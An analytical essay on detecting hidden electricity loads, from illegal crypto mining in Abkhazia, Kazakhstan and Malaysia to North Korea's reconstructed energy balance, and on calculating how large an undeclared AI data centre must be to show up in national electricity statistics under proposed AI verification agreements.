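The Abkhazian authorities have tried most of the available measures against mining. BTCBIT's *Government of Abkhazia Cuts Off Power to 15 Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* describes an early operation against sites with a combined load of about 9 MW, whose owners cooperated. Chernomorenergo's then head had already located some farms in abandoned factories, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Crypto mining threatens Abkhazian power grid*. Miners later moved their machines into private premises. In December 2024 the security service seized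 194 machines in four days. The head of Chernomorenergo complained that total consumption had not fallen, which Coinlive took as a sign that the farms were still running.

They may have been, but this could not be determined from the total load. At 3 kW each, 194 machines draw about 0.6 MW, which is 0.25% of the reduced load of 240 MW. A slightly colder evening would have hidden the effect. By then parliament was debating a ban on mining, and on 18 December one legislator shot another dead. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* reports that the bill had still not had its second reading after the shooting.

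### Shortages as a sign of hidden load

In three of these places, people began to look seriously for miners when power ran short. A shortage can be a clue to a large new load, which uses up spare capacity, and it gives a government a strong reason to search. But a power station failure can equally cause a shortage, and in all three cases something had also gone wrong with supply.

On 14 October 2021 two large units and a boiler failed at three Kazakh power plants, and the grid lost more than 1,000 MW of generation, according to Forkast. KEGOC announced rationing the next day. bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages* notes that KEGOC did not directly blame miners. The failures cut supply by about as much as all the new mining had added to demand. KEGOC's report for 2021 shows that turbines were out of service after emergency stops for 44,366 hours that year,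 up 63% from 27,191 hours in 2020.

The rationing fell on the registered miners because the government knew where they were. KEGOC later cut their planned supply to zero from 24 to 31 January 2022. On 25 January a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. According to the Kazakh government's preliminary account, a short circuit at a power station in Uzbekistan had disconnected 1,000 MW of generation. The registered miners were supposed to be off at the time, though grey miners may still have been straining the grid.

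Consumption in 2022 is somewhat better evidence that mining caused the earlier jump. It was 112.94 TWh, slightly less than in 2021, according to Sevdimaliyev (2023), in *Kazakhstan's electricity production level revealed*. With normal growth of 2% it would have been 116.2 TWh. The gap equals about 370 MW of continuous load, which is plausible for a year in which the government disconnected illegal mines and limited legal ones. Consumption rose as the miners arrived and fell after the authorities cut them off. A weak economy or a mild winter could also produce this sequence, but no other explanation fits the timing of both the rise and the fall as well.

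The Jamestown Foundation's *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis* attributes Abkhazia's electricity shortage in the winter of 2024–25 to low water at the Enguri dam, made worse by illegal mining. Russia's decision to stop supplying power aid worsened it further. An analyst who used the size of the shortage as an estimate of hidden load would have wrongly attributed the lost hydropower to mining.

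### Malaysia's stolen power

Malaysia's miners mostly stole their electricity, so it belongs among non-technical losses. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), had lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, to illegal mining since 2020. Inspectors had found 13,827 premises mining illegally by August 2025, or about 200 a month, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025).

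The ministry gave the loss in money, so the estimated load depends on the price assumed. If TNB valued the power at between 0.40 and 0.57 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the miners took 8 to 11.4 TWh over five years and eight months, an average of 160 to 230 MW. That is 1 to 1.5% of average mainland load, assuming the average is three-quarters of the 20,000 MW peak. A rise in losses of this size over several years would be visible in a good national account, but it would be hard to distinguish from a change in the estimate of technical losses, and it would not have shown where the miners were.

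The premises were small. The average loss at each was about 330,000 ringgit, or 580 to 830 MWh. If a typical miner operated for a year before inspectors arrived, the premises drew 65 to 95 kW, enough for 20 to 30 machines. Penalties could be small too. In October 2022 a court fined one miner 20,000 ringgit for bypassing a meter (Energy Commission, *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00*, 2022).

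TNB keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners and tenants to guide inspections, presumably because someone caught in one shop can rent another. It is also installing smart meters, which record use in real time and reveal tampering. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) describes a pilot project to put meters on distribution transformers, which is the step most relevant to finding an unknown load. These are the last transformers before the customers, and each supplies a street or a row of shops.

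### The feeder balance

A transformer meter allows a utility to draw up an electricity balance for a single local line, or feeder:

unexplained energy = energy entering the line − energy on customers' meters − technical losses

Suppose a transformer supplies a row of shops and flats whose meters record 165 MWh in a 30-day month. A tenant then installs 35 mining machines and powers them through a cable that bypasses one of the meters.

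| MWh in the month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy entering the line | 172 | 250 |
| Energy on customers' meters | 165 | 165 |
| Technical losses, estimated at 4% | 7 | 10 |
| Unexplained energy | 0 | 75 |

The meters on the premises show no change, but the transformer has supplied 75 MWh that nobody paid for, an average of 104 kW over 720 hours. With hourly readings, the utility could also see that the missing power is almost the same at four in the morning as at noon, which is unusual for a shop. It then has to check a few dozen premises, and its list of suspect tenants may shorten the search.

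The method works because the transformer's total is so small. A 2% error in its meter would be 5 MWh a month, or 7 kW, the load of about two machines, whereas a 2% error in Kazakhstan's national consumption would be 260 MW. The Malaysian miner's 75 MWh would be far too small to find even in the accounts of a substation supplying 40 similar transformers, because it would be only 1.1% of their combined energy.

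Miners can blur the balance by spreading out, as Iranian miners do. Three machines in a flat use 6.5 MWh a month, about as much as the technical losses on the example line, so a careless estimate of those losses could hide the machines. The utility also needs an accurate record of which customers are on which transformer, and it must read all the meters over the same period. If its records put a block of flats on the wrong line, one transformer will appear to be losing a lot of power to theft, and its neighbour will appear to supply less power than its customers use.

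A feeder balance would not reveal a mining farm that pays for every kilowatt-hour at a cheap household or factory tariff, because no electricity is unaccounted for. The utility would have to check the customer's own meter instead. The mining should be obvious there, since the Kazakh energy ministry says a single mining machine uses eight times as much electricity as a three-room flat. Ten machines in a rented flat would use as much as 80 such flats.

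A 100 MW site would have its own high-voltage line, so the feeder balance for that line would include only one customer and the line losses. In practice, the balance could fail only if the company running the line misreported the customer or left it out, as the power companies in eastern Kazakhstan did for two years.

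## Reconstructing North Korea's electricity balance from outside

A feeder balance needs a meter at each end of the line, but most customers in North Korea have no meter, and the government publishes almost no energy statistics. Even so, David von Hippel and Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a California research group on energy and security, have been compiling energy balances for the country since the mid-1990s. Their *Laying the Foundations of DPRK Energy Security* (2021) covers 14 years: 1990, 1996, 2000, 2005, 2008 to 2010, and 2014 to 2020. (DPRK is the abbreviation of the country's official name.) They compiled the balances to help foreign governments plan energy aid, not to find hidden loads, but their work shows how much an outsider can learn about electricity use in a closed country.

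### Where the figures come from

Von Hippel and Hayes began with the direct information they could get, including power station capacities, a few official statistics, South Korean studies, work by Russian analysts and news reports. They also drew on their visits to the country in 1998, 2000 and 2009 and questioned other people who travelled or did business there. On the first two visits they measured the frequency of the grid, which should be 60 cycles a second, and several times found it at 50 or below, a sign of a badly overloaded system. A satellite picture from 2019 shows an active smokestack at what is probably a large steelworks, but earlier pictures show no active smokestack there, so they concluded that the plant is often idle.

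Trade records come closest to real measurements, because North Korea's trading partners compile them. According to *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023), published by the specialist website 38 North, Chinese customs recorded 413 GWh of electricity bought from North Korea in 2021, an average of 47 MW. Even these records contain mistakes. Indian figures for 2008 and 2009 show huge shipments of oil products to North Korea, but von Hippel and Hayes think clerks had confused it with South Korea.

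Officials in Pyongyang may not have a complete picture either. Each probably sees only the statistics for their own job, and subordinates reportedly improve the numbers before passing them up. An engineer quoted by Radio Free Asia said the country generated "3.6 million kilowatts per year", which is not a valid unit of generation. If he meant average output, the country generated about 30 TWh a year, but if he meant usable capacity, it probably generated about half that.

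### How supply and demand are made to match

Von Hippel and Hayes estimate supply by multiplying the capacity of each type of power station by the share of the year's possible output they think it achieved. For 2019, they assumed that 4,991 MW of hydroelectric plants produced about 24% of their possible output, or roughly 10,600 GWh.

They estimated industrial demand in 1990 by multiplying the tonnes of steel, cement and other goods produced by the energy needed per tonne. They had almost no figures for North Korean factories, so they took Chinese ones and added at least 10%, or Soviet ones and added 15%. For later years they scaled the 1990 estimate. For example, they assumed that steel output in 2000 was 18% of its 1990 level and that each tonne took 15% more energy, which puts steelworks' electricity use at about 21% of its 1990 level. Their estimates for offices and shops depend partly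 on how often they think the power was off.

Estimated generation and demand do not match at first. For 1996, the first year they updated, the researchers revised generation to meet estimated demand, taking into account what they knew about the power stations. They used the same general approach for later years. Their balance for 2019 is below.

| North Korea, 2019 | GWh | Average load |
|---|---|---|
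| Generation | 15,743 | 1,797 MW |
| Net exports | 232 | 26 MW |
| Power stations' own use | 816 | 93 MW |
| Coal mines and oil refining | 1,165 | 133 MW |
| Losses | 3,921 | 448 MW |
| Industry | 3,610 | 412 MW |
| Military | 2,450 | 280 MW |
| Shops, offices and public buildings | 1,219 | 139 MW |
| Transport | 1,017 | 116 MW |
| Households | 1,016 | 116 MW |
| Farming and fishing | 298 | 34 MW |
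| Statistical difference | About 0 | About 0 |

The method sets the statistical difference to zero, so that figure could never reveal an undeclared load. Von Hippel and Hayes argue that one bad assumption is unlikely to spoil the overall result, because they built the balance from many independent pieces. That is a fair defence of the total, but not of any single row. For example, they put losses at a little over a quarter of the power leaving the stations, while other estimates range from an official 16% to more than 50%. For 2019, that range would mean losses of anywhere from 270 MW to more than 850 MW.

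Rationing can also hide a new industrial load. North Koreans use as much electricity as they can get, so a new 100 MW site on the grid would mostly take power from other customers. Generation might not rise at all, in which case an analyst with perfect figures for the country's power stations would see no change, even though some towns had longer blackouts.

### The military placeholder

A secret site would most naturally belong in the military row of the balance. Von Hippel, Hayes and Cavazos (2015) explain how they estimated military use in *An Updated Estimate of Energy Use in the Armed Forces*. Foreign analysts have good counts of North Korea's tanks, ships and aircraft, which help in estimating oil use but not electricity use. The electricity estimate for 1990 has three parts.

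Arms factories are the smallest item, at only 7 GWh even in 2019. The researchers estimated how much steel the forces would need to replace worn-out equipment, then how much electricity it would take to process it. For buildings, they assumed 20 million square metres of floor space, about 17 for each member of the armed forces, and 55 kWh per square metre a year, which gives 1,100 GWh. They then added a "placeholder" of 10 million gigajoules, or 2,778 GWh, for everything else, including radar stations, the missile programme and the nuclear research programme, which they thought might need about 5 MW.

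In 1990 the placeholder was an average load of 317 MW, about 70% of the military total. For later years, von Hippel and Hayes scaled down the loads for buildings and the placeholder together, to 63% of their 1990 levels by 2019. About 200 MW of the 280 MW in the table therefore still comes from the placeholder.

The researchers chose a round number for the placeholder rather than calculating it by subtracting everything else, and their estimate of generation had to be high enough to cover it. If the true figure were half as large, they could lower their generation estimate or raise another row and the account would still balance. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the military's share of electricity use rose from 11.6% in 1990 to 22.2% in 2010, but the increase comes largely from their assumption that civilian use fell faster. The placeholder is more than large enough to cover a secret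 100 MW data centre.

### A gap of 1,130 MW between two estimates

Statistics Korea, South Korea's statistical office, publishes its own estimates of North Korea's electricity generation. 38 North compared them with the Nautilus figures for 2020.

| Generation in 2020 | Statistics Korea | Nautilus | Gap | Gap as average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 12.8 TWh | 10.7 TWh | 2.1 TWh | 240 MW |
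| Thermal, mostly coal | 11.2 TWh | 3.3 TWh | 7.9 TWh | 900 MW |
| Total | 23.9 TWh | 14.0 TWh | 9.9 TWh | 1,130 MW |

The two estimates differ by the output of a large power station running all year, and most of the gap is in thermal power. Nautilus assumes that the coal plants produced about 9% of their maximum output, but closing the thermal gap would require about 35%. 38 North found too little information about either method to explain the disagreement.

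Several pieces of evidence favor the lower estimate. Von Hippel and Hayes heard from people in the industry that acid gases and untreated water had badly corroded the boilers, many of which date from the 1950s and 1960s. J.Y. Yoon, a South Korean specialist, agreed with them that generation in 2007 could have been as low as about 16 TWh, when his country's analysts were estimating 23.7 TWh. In 2021, a North Korean official said that 70% of the country's energy came from renewables, which is closer to hydropower's share in the Nautilus figures (76%) than in the South Korean ones (54%).

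However, the two sets of estimates are not fully independent. Von Hippel and Hayes took their 2005 figures for thermal generation from a South Korean institute and used the South Korean estimates to decide how much total output fell in 2009. Their later figures for steel and cement come from South Korea's central bank. Agreement between the two sets about whether output rose or fell in a given year is therefore weak evidence.

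Following one series over time would not help much. Statistics Korea's total for North Korea rose by 1.6 TWh between 2020 and 2021, equivalent to about 180 MW of continuous output, while hydropower rose by 3.3 TWh and thermal power fell. Its estimate for 2024 was 25.3 TWh (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Why centrifuges are hard to find this way

Analysts have looked hardest for the plants where North Korea enriches uranium. Electricity use was a useful guide to the Soviet diffusion plant in the Urals, which drew roughly 1,000 MW, but North Korea uses gas centrifuges, which need much less power. A centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum, so the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes far better than a diffusion barrier does, so the gas goes through fewer stages. Friction is also low, so the motors need little power to keep the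 cylinders spinning.

*A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, estimates that the plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, has 3,936 centrifuges. North Korean scientists have claimed about 4 separative work units (SWU) a year for each machine, so the plant's capacity would be about 15,700 SWU a year. At the rates used earlier for Soviet warheads, that would be enough for three or four bombs a year. The table shows how much electricity a plant of this size would need with different technologies. The figure for modern centrifuges is typical of commercial plants, and the figure for older ones is a cautious assumption.

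| Technology | kWh per SWU | Annual use | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern commercial centrifuges | 50 | 0.8 GWh | 0.09 MW |
| Older, less efficient centrifuges | 200 | 3.1 GWh | 0.36 MW |
| American diffusion plant | 2,500 | 39 GWh | 4.5 MW |
| Early Soviet diffusion plant | 8,800 | 139 GWh | 16 MW |

Even three plants like Kangson with the older centrifuges would use only about 1 MW, a thousandth of the gap between the Nautilus and South Korean estimates. Cooling and lighting would not add enough to matter. A diffusion plant of the same capacity would also use too little power to detect within the gap, because North Korea's programme is much smaller than the Soviet one. A 100 MW data centre would be far easier to detect, since it would use nearly 300 times as much power as Kangson, but its load would still be less than a tenth of the gap.

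### How analysts found the enrichment sites

The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) used satellite pictures to make the plant public. The magazine reported that the plant had been running for more than a decade and was just over five kilometres from a district of the capital, near a road that visitors used.

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) also relied on satellite pictures but came to the opposite conclusion. It accepted that evidence about technology transfers from Pakistan and North Korea's own purchases pointed to at least one enrichment site besides the known plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear research centre. But it judged that nobody had credibly identified such a site.

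North Korea largely settled the question itself in September 2024, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. Analysts compared them with satellite images of the Kangson plant, which North Korea had extended earlier that year. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) concluded that the photographs were probably taken there.

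Analysts noticed the next site much sooner. According to CSIS, satellite pictures from mid-December 2024 show workers digging foundations at Yongbyon. The finished building measures about 48 by 120 metres, almost the same size as Kangson's main hall. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that its power supply and cooling were also similar, and CSIS found that the pictures supported this. Electricity did provide a clue here, but only at the level of one building, and only because analysts could compare it with Kangson.

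### What Russia has stopped publishing

North Korea has been secretive for decades, whereas Russia published detailed energy statistics and has been withdrawing them in stages since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On 24 June that year CDU TEK, a data office under the Energy Ministry, indefinitely stopped several monthly reports. Interfax's *CDU TEK stops disclosing data on gas, coal, oil refining, drilling* (2022) lists gas output by company and industrial gas use by region among them. The government classified oil and gas production figures in 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Limits Access to Key Economic and Demographic Data Amid Downturn Concerns* (2025), and has also made customs data confidential.

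Rosstat, Russia's state statistics service, stopped publishing petrol output in May 2024. The Energy Ministry said traders could use the numbers to manipulate the market (Interfax's *Russia stops publishing data on gasoline production* (2024)), while The Moscow Times links the change to drone strikes blamed on Ukraine. In August Rosstat also stopped publishing monthly output of diesel, fuel oil, liquefied gas and coke (Interfax's *Russia completely stops disclosing data on oil product production* (2024)). It kept only a monthly rate of change for coke and oil products together.

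Russia still publishes its main electricity figures. Rosstat put 2025 generation at 1,194 TWh, with separate totals for thermal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants (TASS's *Power generation in Russia down 1.5% year on year in 2025*). The grid operator put consumption at 1,161 TWh, excluding isolated networks, according to Enerdata's *Russia's power consumption dipped by 0.8% in 2025, generation fell by 1.2%*. The two totals cover different areas, so the gap between them is not a statistical difference. Even the two reported falls in generation, 1.5% and 1.2%, differ by the equivalent of roughly 400 MW of average output.

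The main loss for outside analysts is the ability to check those electricity figures against fuel use. The regional gas series was the most useful for finding a site with its own gas turbines. A 100 MW site of that kind would burn about 180 million cubic metres of gas a year, which could stand out in a region with little industry. Without monthly figures for fuel oil and diesel, analysts also have a harder time judging how much power smaller generators could have produced. They can partly replace the customs data with other countries' export records, as von Hippel and Hayes did for North Korea, but no foreign government records how much gas a Russian factory burns.

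## The smallest AI data centre a national balance could reveal

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would use power data to look for secret data centres. For some countries, the published statistics are good enough to calculate how large such a site would have to be to show up in the national electricity balance. Most governments publish much better figures than North Korea, where nobody could find a 100 MW data centre in the balance.

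### What the proposals expect from power data

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. They count it as a "national technical means", a method that a government can use without the consent of the country it suspects. The government could steal grid data or use its own devices to measure activity on the grid. It could then estimate how much computing a site did from the energy reaching it. As a precedent, they cite the use of energy figures to check China's GDP. They warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, but don't say how large.

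Scher and Thiergart list "power grid analysis" as an intelligence method and would extend it to off-grid generation. They doubt it would work against small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 MW.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. It then examines how small a site could be before each detection method stops working. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 MW around the clock. The local utility would see that load, but the loads of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same. At 100 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 100 kW, which would put it among millions of ordinary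 American businesses. Power monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government is unlikely to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten still see some value in combining it with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of power.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, and grid statistics are not one of them. The plan does include power meters, but inside data centres that a country has already declared.

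These works all discuss the power drawn by individual sites, but none tests whether a hidden site would show up in a country's published balance.

### Deriving the detection floor

Suppose a country's statistical difference was 300 GWh last year and 500 GWh this year. The 200 GWh rise is notable only if the figure normally moves by much less. The analyst therefore needs to know the usual size of the yearly changes, which the standard deviation measures.

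Let D be the country's annual consumption in GWh, including losses. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the statistical difference, with the difference expressed as a share of consumption. In an ordinary year, the difference changes by roughly s × D GWh.

The analyst has to choose an alarm level. If the changes follow the usual bell curve, a rise of more than 1.645 × s × D happens by chance in one year out of 20, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%. A hidden load of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because ordinary errors are as likely to mask part of it as to add to it. To catch the load nine times out of ten, it has to be larger than the alarm level by another 1.282 × s × D. The two multipliers add up to about 2.9, which is the k in this formula:

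detection floor in MW = k × s × D / 8.76

Dividing D by 8.76 converts annual consumption to average load, so the smallest detectable site is 2.9 × s times the country's average load. If s is 0.1%, a 100 MW site would be detectable only in a country that uses less than about 300 TWh a year. That limit falls to about 60 TWh if s is 0.5% and about 30 TWh if s is 1%.

The formula assumes that the load starts at full power on 1 January, takes its electricity from the grid and is missing from the consumption records. A site that opened on 1 July would add only half its annual use to the first year's figure, so the smallest site the balance could reveal that year would be twice as large.

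It also assumes that the statisticians keep using the same methods, but they often change them for good reasons. The United Nations country notes describe Kazakhstan's statistics committee as constantly working to improve its data, and each improvement could change the difference by more than a data centre would.

Finally, the supply figures have to be complete. If a government leaves the electricity for a secret site out of its generation figures, supply and recorded use will still match.

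### The United States, worked in full

The EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2023* (2024) tabulates eleven years of "losses and unaccounted for", the residual in the US electricity balance. In this table, consumption means total supply minus exports.

| Year | Losses and unaccounted for, TWh | Consumption including losses, TWh | Share | Change in share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 255.2 | 4,123.5 | 6.19% | – |
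| 2014 | 243.5 | 4,146.8 | 5.87% | −0.32 |
| 2015 | 245.2 | 4,145.4 | 5.92% | +0.04 |
| 2016 | 241.8 | 4,144.1 | 5.83% | −0.08 |
| 2017 | 227.4 | 4,091.8 | 5.56% | −0.28 |
| 2018 | 222.4 | 4,225.4 | 5.26% | −0.30 |
| 2019 | 215.2 | 4,169.6 | 5.16% | −0.10 |
| 2020 | 200.7 | 4,057.1 | 4.95% | −0.21 |
| 2021 | 204.2 | 4,149.0 | 4.92% | −0.02 |
| 2022 | 205.0 | 4,271.9 | 4.80% | −0.12 |
| 2023 | 191.0 | 4,202.2 | 4.55% | −0.25 |

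The average change is −0.16 points a year, and the standard deviation around that average is 0.124 points. Multiplying 0.124% by 2023 consumption gives 5.2 TWh. The floor is then:

2.9 × 0.00124 × 4,202,175 / 8.76 ≈ 1,730 MW

A site would need about 1.3 million H100s to draw that much power. Smaller sites have a worse chance of setting off the alarm:

| Hidden load | Chance of an alarm in its first full year |
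|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 100 MW | 7% |
| 500 MW | 21% |
| 1,000 MW | 51% |
| 1,730 MW | 90% |

The test is practically useless for detecting a 100 MW site because an alarm is almost as likely without one as with one.

Ten yearly changes give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 0.09% to 0.23%, so the true floor could be between 1,200 and 3,200 MW. Allowing for this uncertainty in the test raises k to roughly 3.4 and the floor to about 2,000 MW.

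Some of the noise in the American line comes from timing, because power plants report generation by calendar month while sales figures come from bills that cover different periods. If the average billing cut-off moved by half a day from one year to the next, annual sales would change by about 5.3 TWh, as much as the standard deviation.

Subtracting the technical losses that the line includes would not improve the test. The EIA's *How much electricity is lost in electricity transmission and distribution* gives average losses in the wires of about 5% between 2018 and 2022. The whole line in the table above also averaged 5.0% in those years, so the subtraction would leave nothing to examine. The EIA's loss estimates are also not an independent check, because they come from its accounts of supply and use.

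The steady fall is a bigger worry, because the line shrank by 64 TWh in ten years, equal to 7,300 MW of average load. The calculation treats this decline as normal and measures departures from it. That is reasonable if the cause is gradual, such as better equipment or better reporting. An analyst who didn't trust the trend and expected no change each year would have to use an s of 0.20%, which raises the floor to 2,800 MW.

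### Eight countries

Only the American value of s comes from a ten-year series of the leftover line. For the other seven countries, the table shows the floor at three assumed values of s. Consumption is for 2025 in China, Britain and Ireland, 2023 in the United States and 2022 in Kazakhstan. The totals for India, the United Arab Emirates and Iceland are rounded, and the Irish total excludes losses.

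| Country | Consumption, TWh | Average load, MW | Floor if s = 0.1% | Floor if s = 0.5% | Floor if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 | 1,184,000 | 3,400 MW | 17,200 MW | 34,300 MW |
| United States | 4,202 | 480,000 | 1,400 MW | 7,000 MW | 13,900 MW |
| India | 2,000 | 228,000 | 660 MW | 3,300 MW | 6,600 MW |
| United Kingdom | 323 | 36,900 | 107 MW | 530 MW | 1,070 MW |
| United Arab Emirates | 165 | 18,800 | 55 MW | 270 MW | 550 MW |
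| Kazakhstan | 113 | 12,900 | 37 MW | 190 MW | 370 MW |
| Ireland | 33 | 3,770 | 11 MW | 55 MW | 110 MW |
| Iceland | 20 | 2,280 | 7 MW | 33 MW | 66 MW |

Countries differ so much in size that a 100 MW site would stand out in China or India only if s were extremely small, but would stand out in Iceland even with a rather poor balance.

A rough estimate of s can start from Britain's rules, under which the statistical difference normally stays within 0.5% of demand either way. If the difference were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and independent from year to year, s would be 0.41% and the floor about 440 MW. The differences for 2012 and 2025 were both under 0.2%, so s may be closer to 0.1% or 0.2%, which would lower the floor to between 107 and 210 MW.

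British statisticians adjust their demand figures by several per cent before they publish the difference between supply and demand, and their judgement may vary from year to year. If the adjustments varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point of final consumption, that alone would make the smallest detectable data centre about 900 MW.

India's s is probably well above 0.1%, since utilities there supply many unmetered farms and have to estimate their use. Iceland is at the other extreme, with a plausible s of 0.1% to 0.5%. Aluminium smelters use more than half of its electricity and a handful of companies generate nearly all of it, so a few good meters measure most of both production and consumption. At that level of s, a 100 MW site missing from the consumption records would be easy to detect.

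Running the test on many countries would also produce false alarms. The IEA publishes a short form of the electricity balance for 152 countries. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag seven or eight of them in an average year even if none had any hidden load. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would reduce this to less than one a year on average, but it would raise the American floor to 2,300 MW and every other floor by about a third.

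### Differences that are always zero

If a country reports a difference of zero every year, it has probably calculated one side of the account from the other, in which case no missing load could ever appear as a gap. The formula still gives a floor of 0 MW, because s is zero, and this would imply that an analyst could detect a load of any size.

Some statistical offices say that they do this. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, explains in its table *Electricity balance sheet; supply and consumption* that it calculates consumption from the supply figures. This is a sensible way to produce a quick quarterly total, but it leaves no independent consumption figure to compare with supply. Outside researchers removed the same comparison for North Korea when they adjusted generation to match estimated demand.

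An analyst should also flag China, whose difference for 2012 was implausibly small, at 0.01% of supply. If that difference changed by about as much each year, the formula would give a floor of 340 MW, a fifth of the US floor, even though China uses about two and a half times as much electricity.

International databases can hide the problem when they include estimates. The IEA says it estimated some of its provisional data for 2024. An estimate based on the previous year's proportions would make the year-to-year change look smaller than it was. Before calculating s, an analyst should therefore check whether the country measured both supply and consumption, and exclude any years with figures that someone else estimated.

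### Searching the consumption figures

When the difference is useless, the analyst can instead look for an unexplained jump in recorded consumption. This method also suits a site whose supplier bills it normally but records it under the wrong heading. The formula is the same, except that the standard deviation of the yearly changes in consumption replaces s × D.

| Series | Standard deviation of yearly changes | Floor |
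|---|---|---|
| US losses and unaccounted for, 2013–2023 | 5.2 TWh | 1,730 MW |
| US commercial sales, 2013–2023 | 37 TWh | 12,400 MW |
| All metered consumption in Ireland, 2015–2025 | 0.51 TWh | 170 MW |
| Irish consumption without declared data centres, 2015–2025 | 0.40 TWh | 130 MW |

American commercial electricity sales are a very poor place to look for an undeclared data centre. They fell by 73 TWh in the pandemic year of 2020 and rose by 103 TWh over the next two years, and swings of that size would hide a dozen 1,000 MW sites. Correcting for weather and economic activity could reduce the smallest detectable load, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

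Ireland is much more promising. Subtracting the declared data centres lowers the detection floor from 170 to 130 MW, because their growth has been uneven. A new 100 MW site that its supplier had misclassified would have about a 70% chance of being flagged. But a foreign analyst would have to trust that nobody had told the Irish statistics office to leave a site out of its count.

### Would better data lower the floor?

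A site that keeps running raises the statistical difference every year, so the analyst can compare the average for several years before it started with the average for several years after. If each year's errors are independent, using four years on each side halves the floor. The American floor would fall to about 860 MW, but the analyst would have to wait four years for the result, plus the usual publication delay.

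The averaging works only if the errors are independent. If the difference drifts over time, comparing periods further apart makes the comparison less reliable. The American line averaged 5.45% of consumption in 2016–2019 and 4.80% in 2020–2023, a fall equal to about 3,100 MW. If a secret 1,000 MW site had started in 2020, the fall would have been about 2,100 MW, and without a good explanation for the trend, nobody could have said which fall was normal.

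Statisticians can check for drift by comparing each yearly change with the next. Independent yearly errors produce a correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring changes, because an unusually high year tends to be followed by a fall. Pure drift produces a correlation near zero. The American figure is −0.18, but ten changes are too few to rule out either.

**Regional balances.** Dividing a country into regions makes each site a larger share of the balance it appears in. If the 5.2 TWh of noise in the American balance came from 50 equal regions with unrelated errors, each region's standard deviation would be 0.74 TWh. With 50 tests instead of one, k would have to rise to about 4.4 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The smallest detectable load would still fall from 1,730 MW to about 370 MW.

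In practice the improvement would be smaller. A region's balance needs a figure for the power crossing its borders, and the EIA calculates that figure for US states as whatever remains after everything else is counted. An error in one state's trade would then appear with the opposite sign in its neighbours'. Regional data can also be unreliable. For years, the energy totals of China's provinces added up to far more than the national total. Regional balances work best where there are meters on every line into the region, as in the feeder balances that Malaysia's utility is testing as a way to find miners. Normally only the grid operator has those readings.

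Hourly data show night-time demand separately, and a data centre's steady load makes up its largest share of the total at night, when most other demand is low. Hourly figures also come out quickly, so they could in principle cut the wait from years to weeks.

An hourly national series usually gives only total demand, not a separate measurement of what customers used, so the analyst would have to predict the night-time minimum from the weather, the calendar and the state of the economy. In a country with a minimum of 2,500 MW, detecting a data centre as small as 50 MW would require predicting that minimum to within about 17 MW, or 0.7%. Averaging over the year's 8,760 readings would only partly reduce the error, because an unusually cold month or a closed factory affects hundreds of hours in a row.

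Hourly data would be most useful for following up an alarm from the annual figures, since they could show whether the missing electricity was a constant load or something that came and went with the heating season.

Power stations of a given type burn a fairly stable amount of fuel per unit of electricity. If they burn much more than their reported output requires, some of the electricity may be missing from the reports. Comparing fuel burned with reported output is valuable because it can test the supply figures, which the balance relies on but cannot check.

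The EIA's annual tables give both the gas that American plants burned to make electricity and the electricity they made with it. In 2013 they needed 216 cubic metres of gas per MWh. By 2023, after operators had built more efficient plants, they needed 208. The yearly changes averaged −0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.78%. Gas plants produced 1,806 TWh in 2023, so the floor is:

2.9 × 0.0078 × 1,806,063 / 8.76 ≈ 4,700 MW

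This is nearly three times the floor for the electricity balance. The mix of plants changes each year, and so does the number of hours they run at part load, when they waste more fuel. The test is also weaker than it looks because each plant reports its fuel and output on the same form, so someone hiding some of the output could adjust the fuel figure as well.

A better version of the check would compare the power stations' fuel with figures from the companies that sold or shipped it. The same arithmetic suggests that this could find a hidden load as small as about 2.3% of a country's fuel-fired generation. In Kazakhstan, where fuel-fired generation is roughly 100 TWh a year, the smallest detectable load would be around 260 MW. The limit would probably be higher for coal than for gas, because the energy in a tonne of coal varies.

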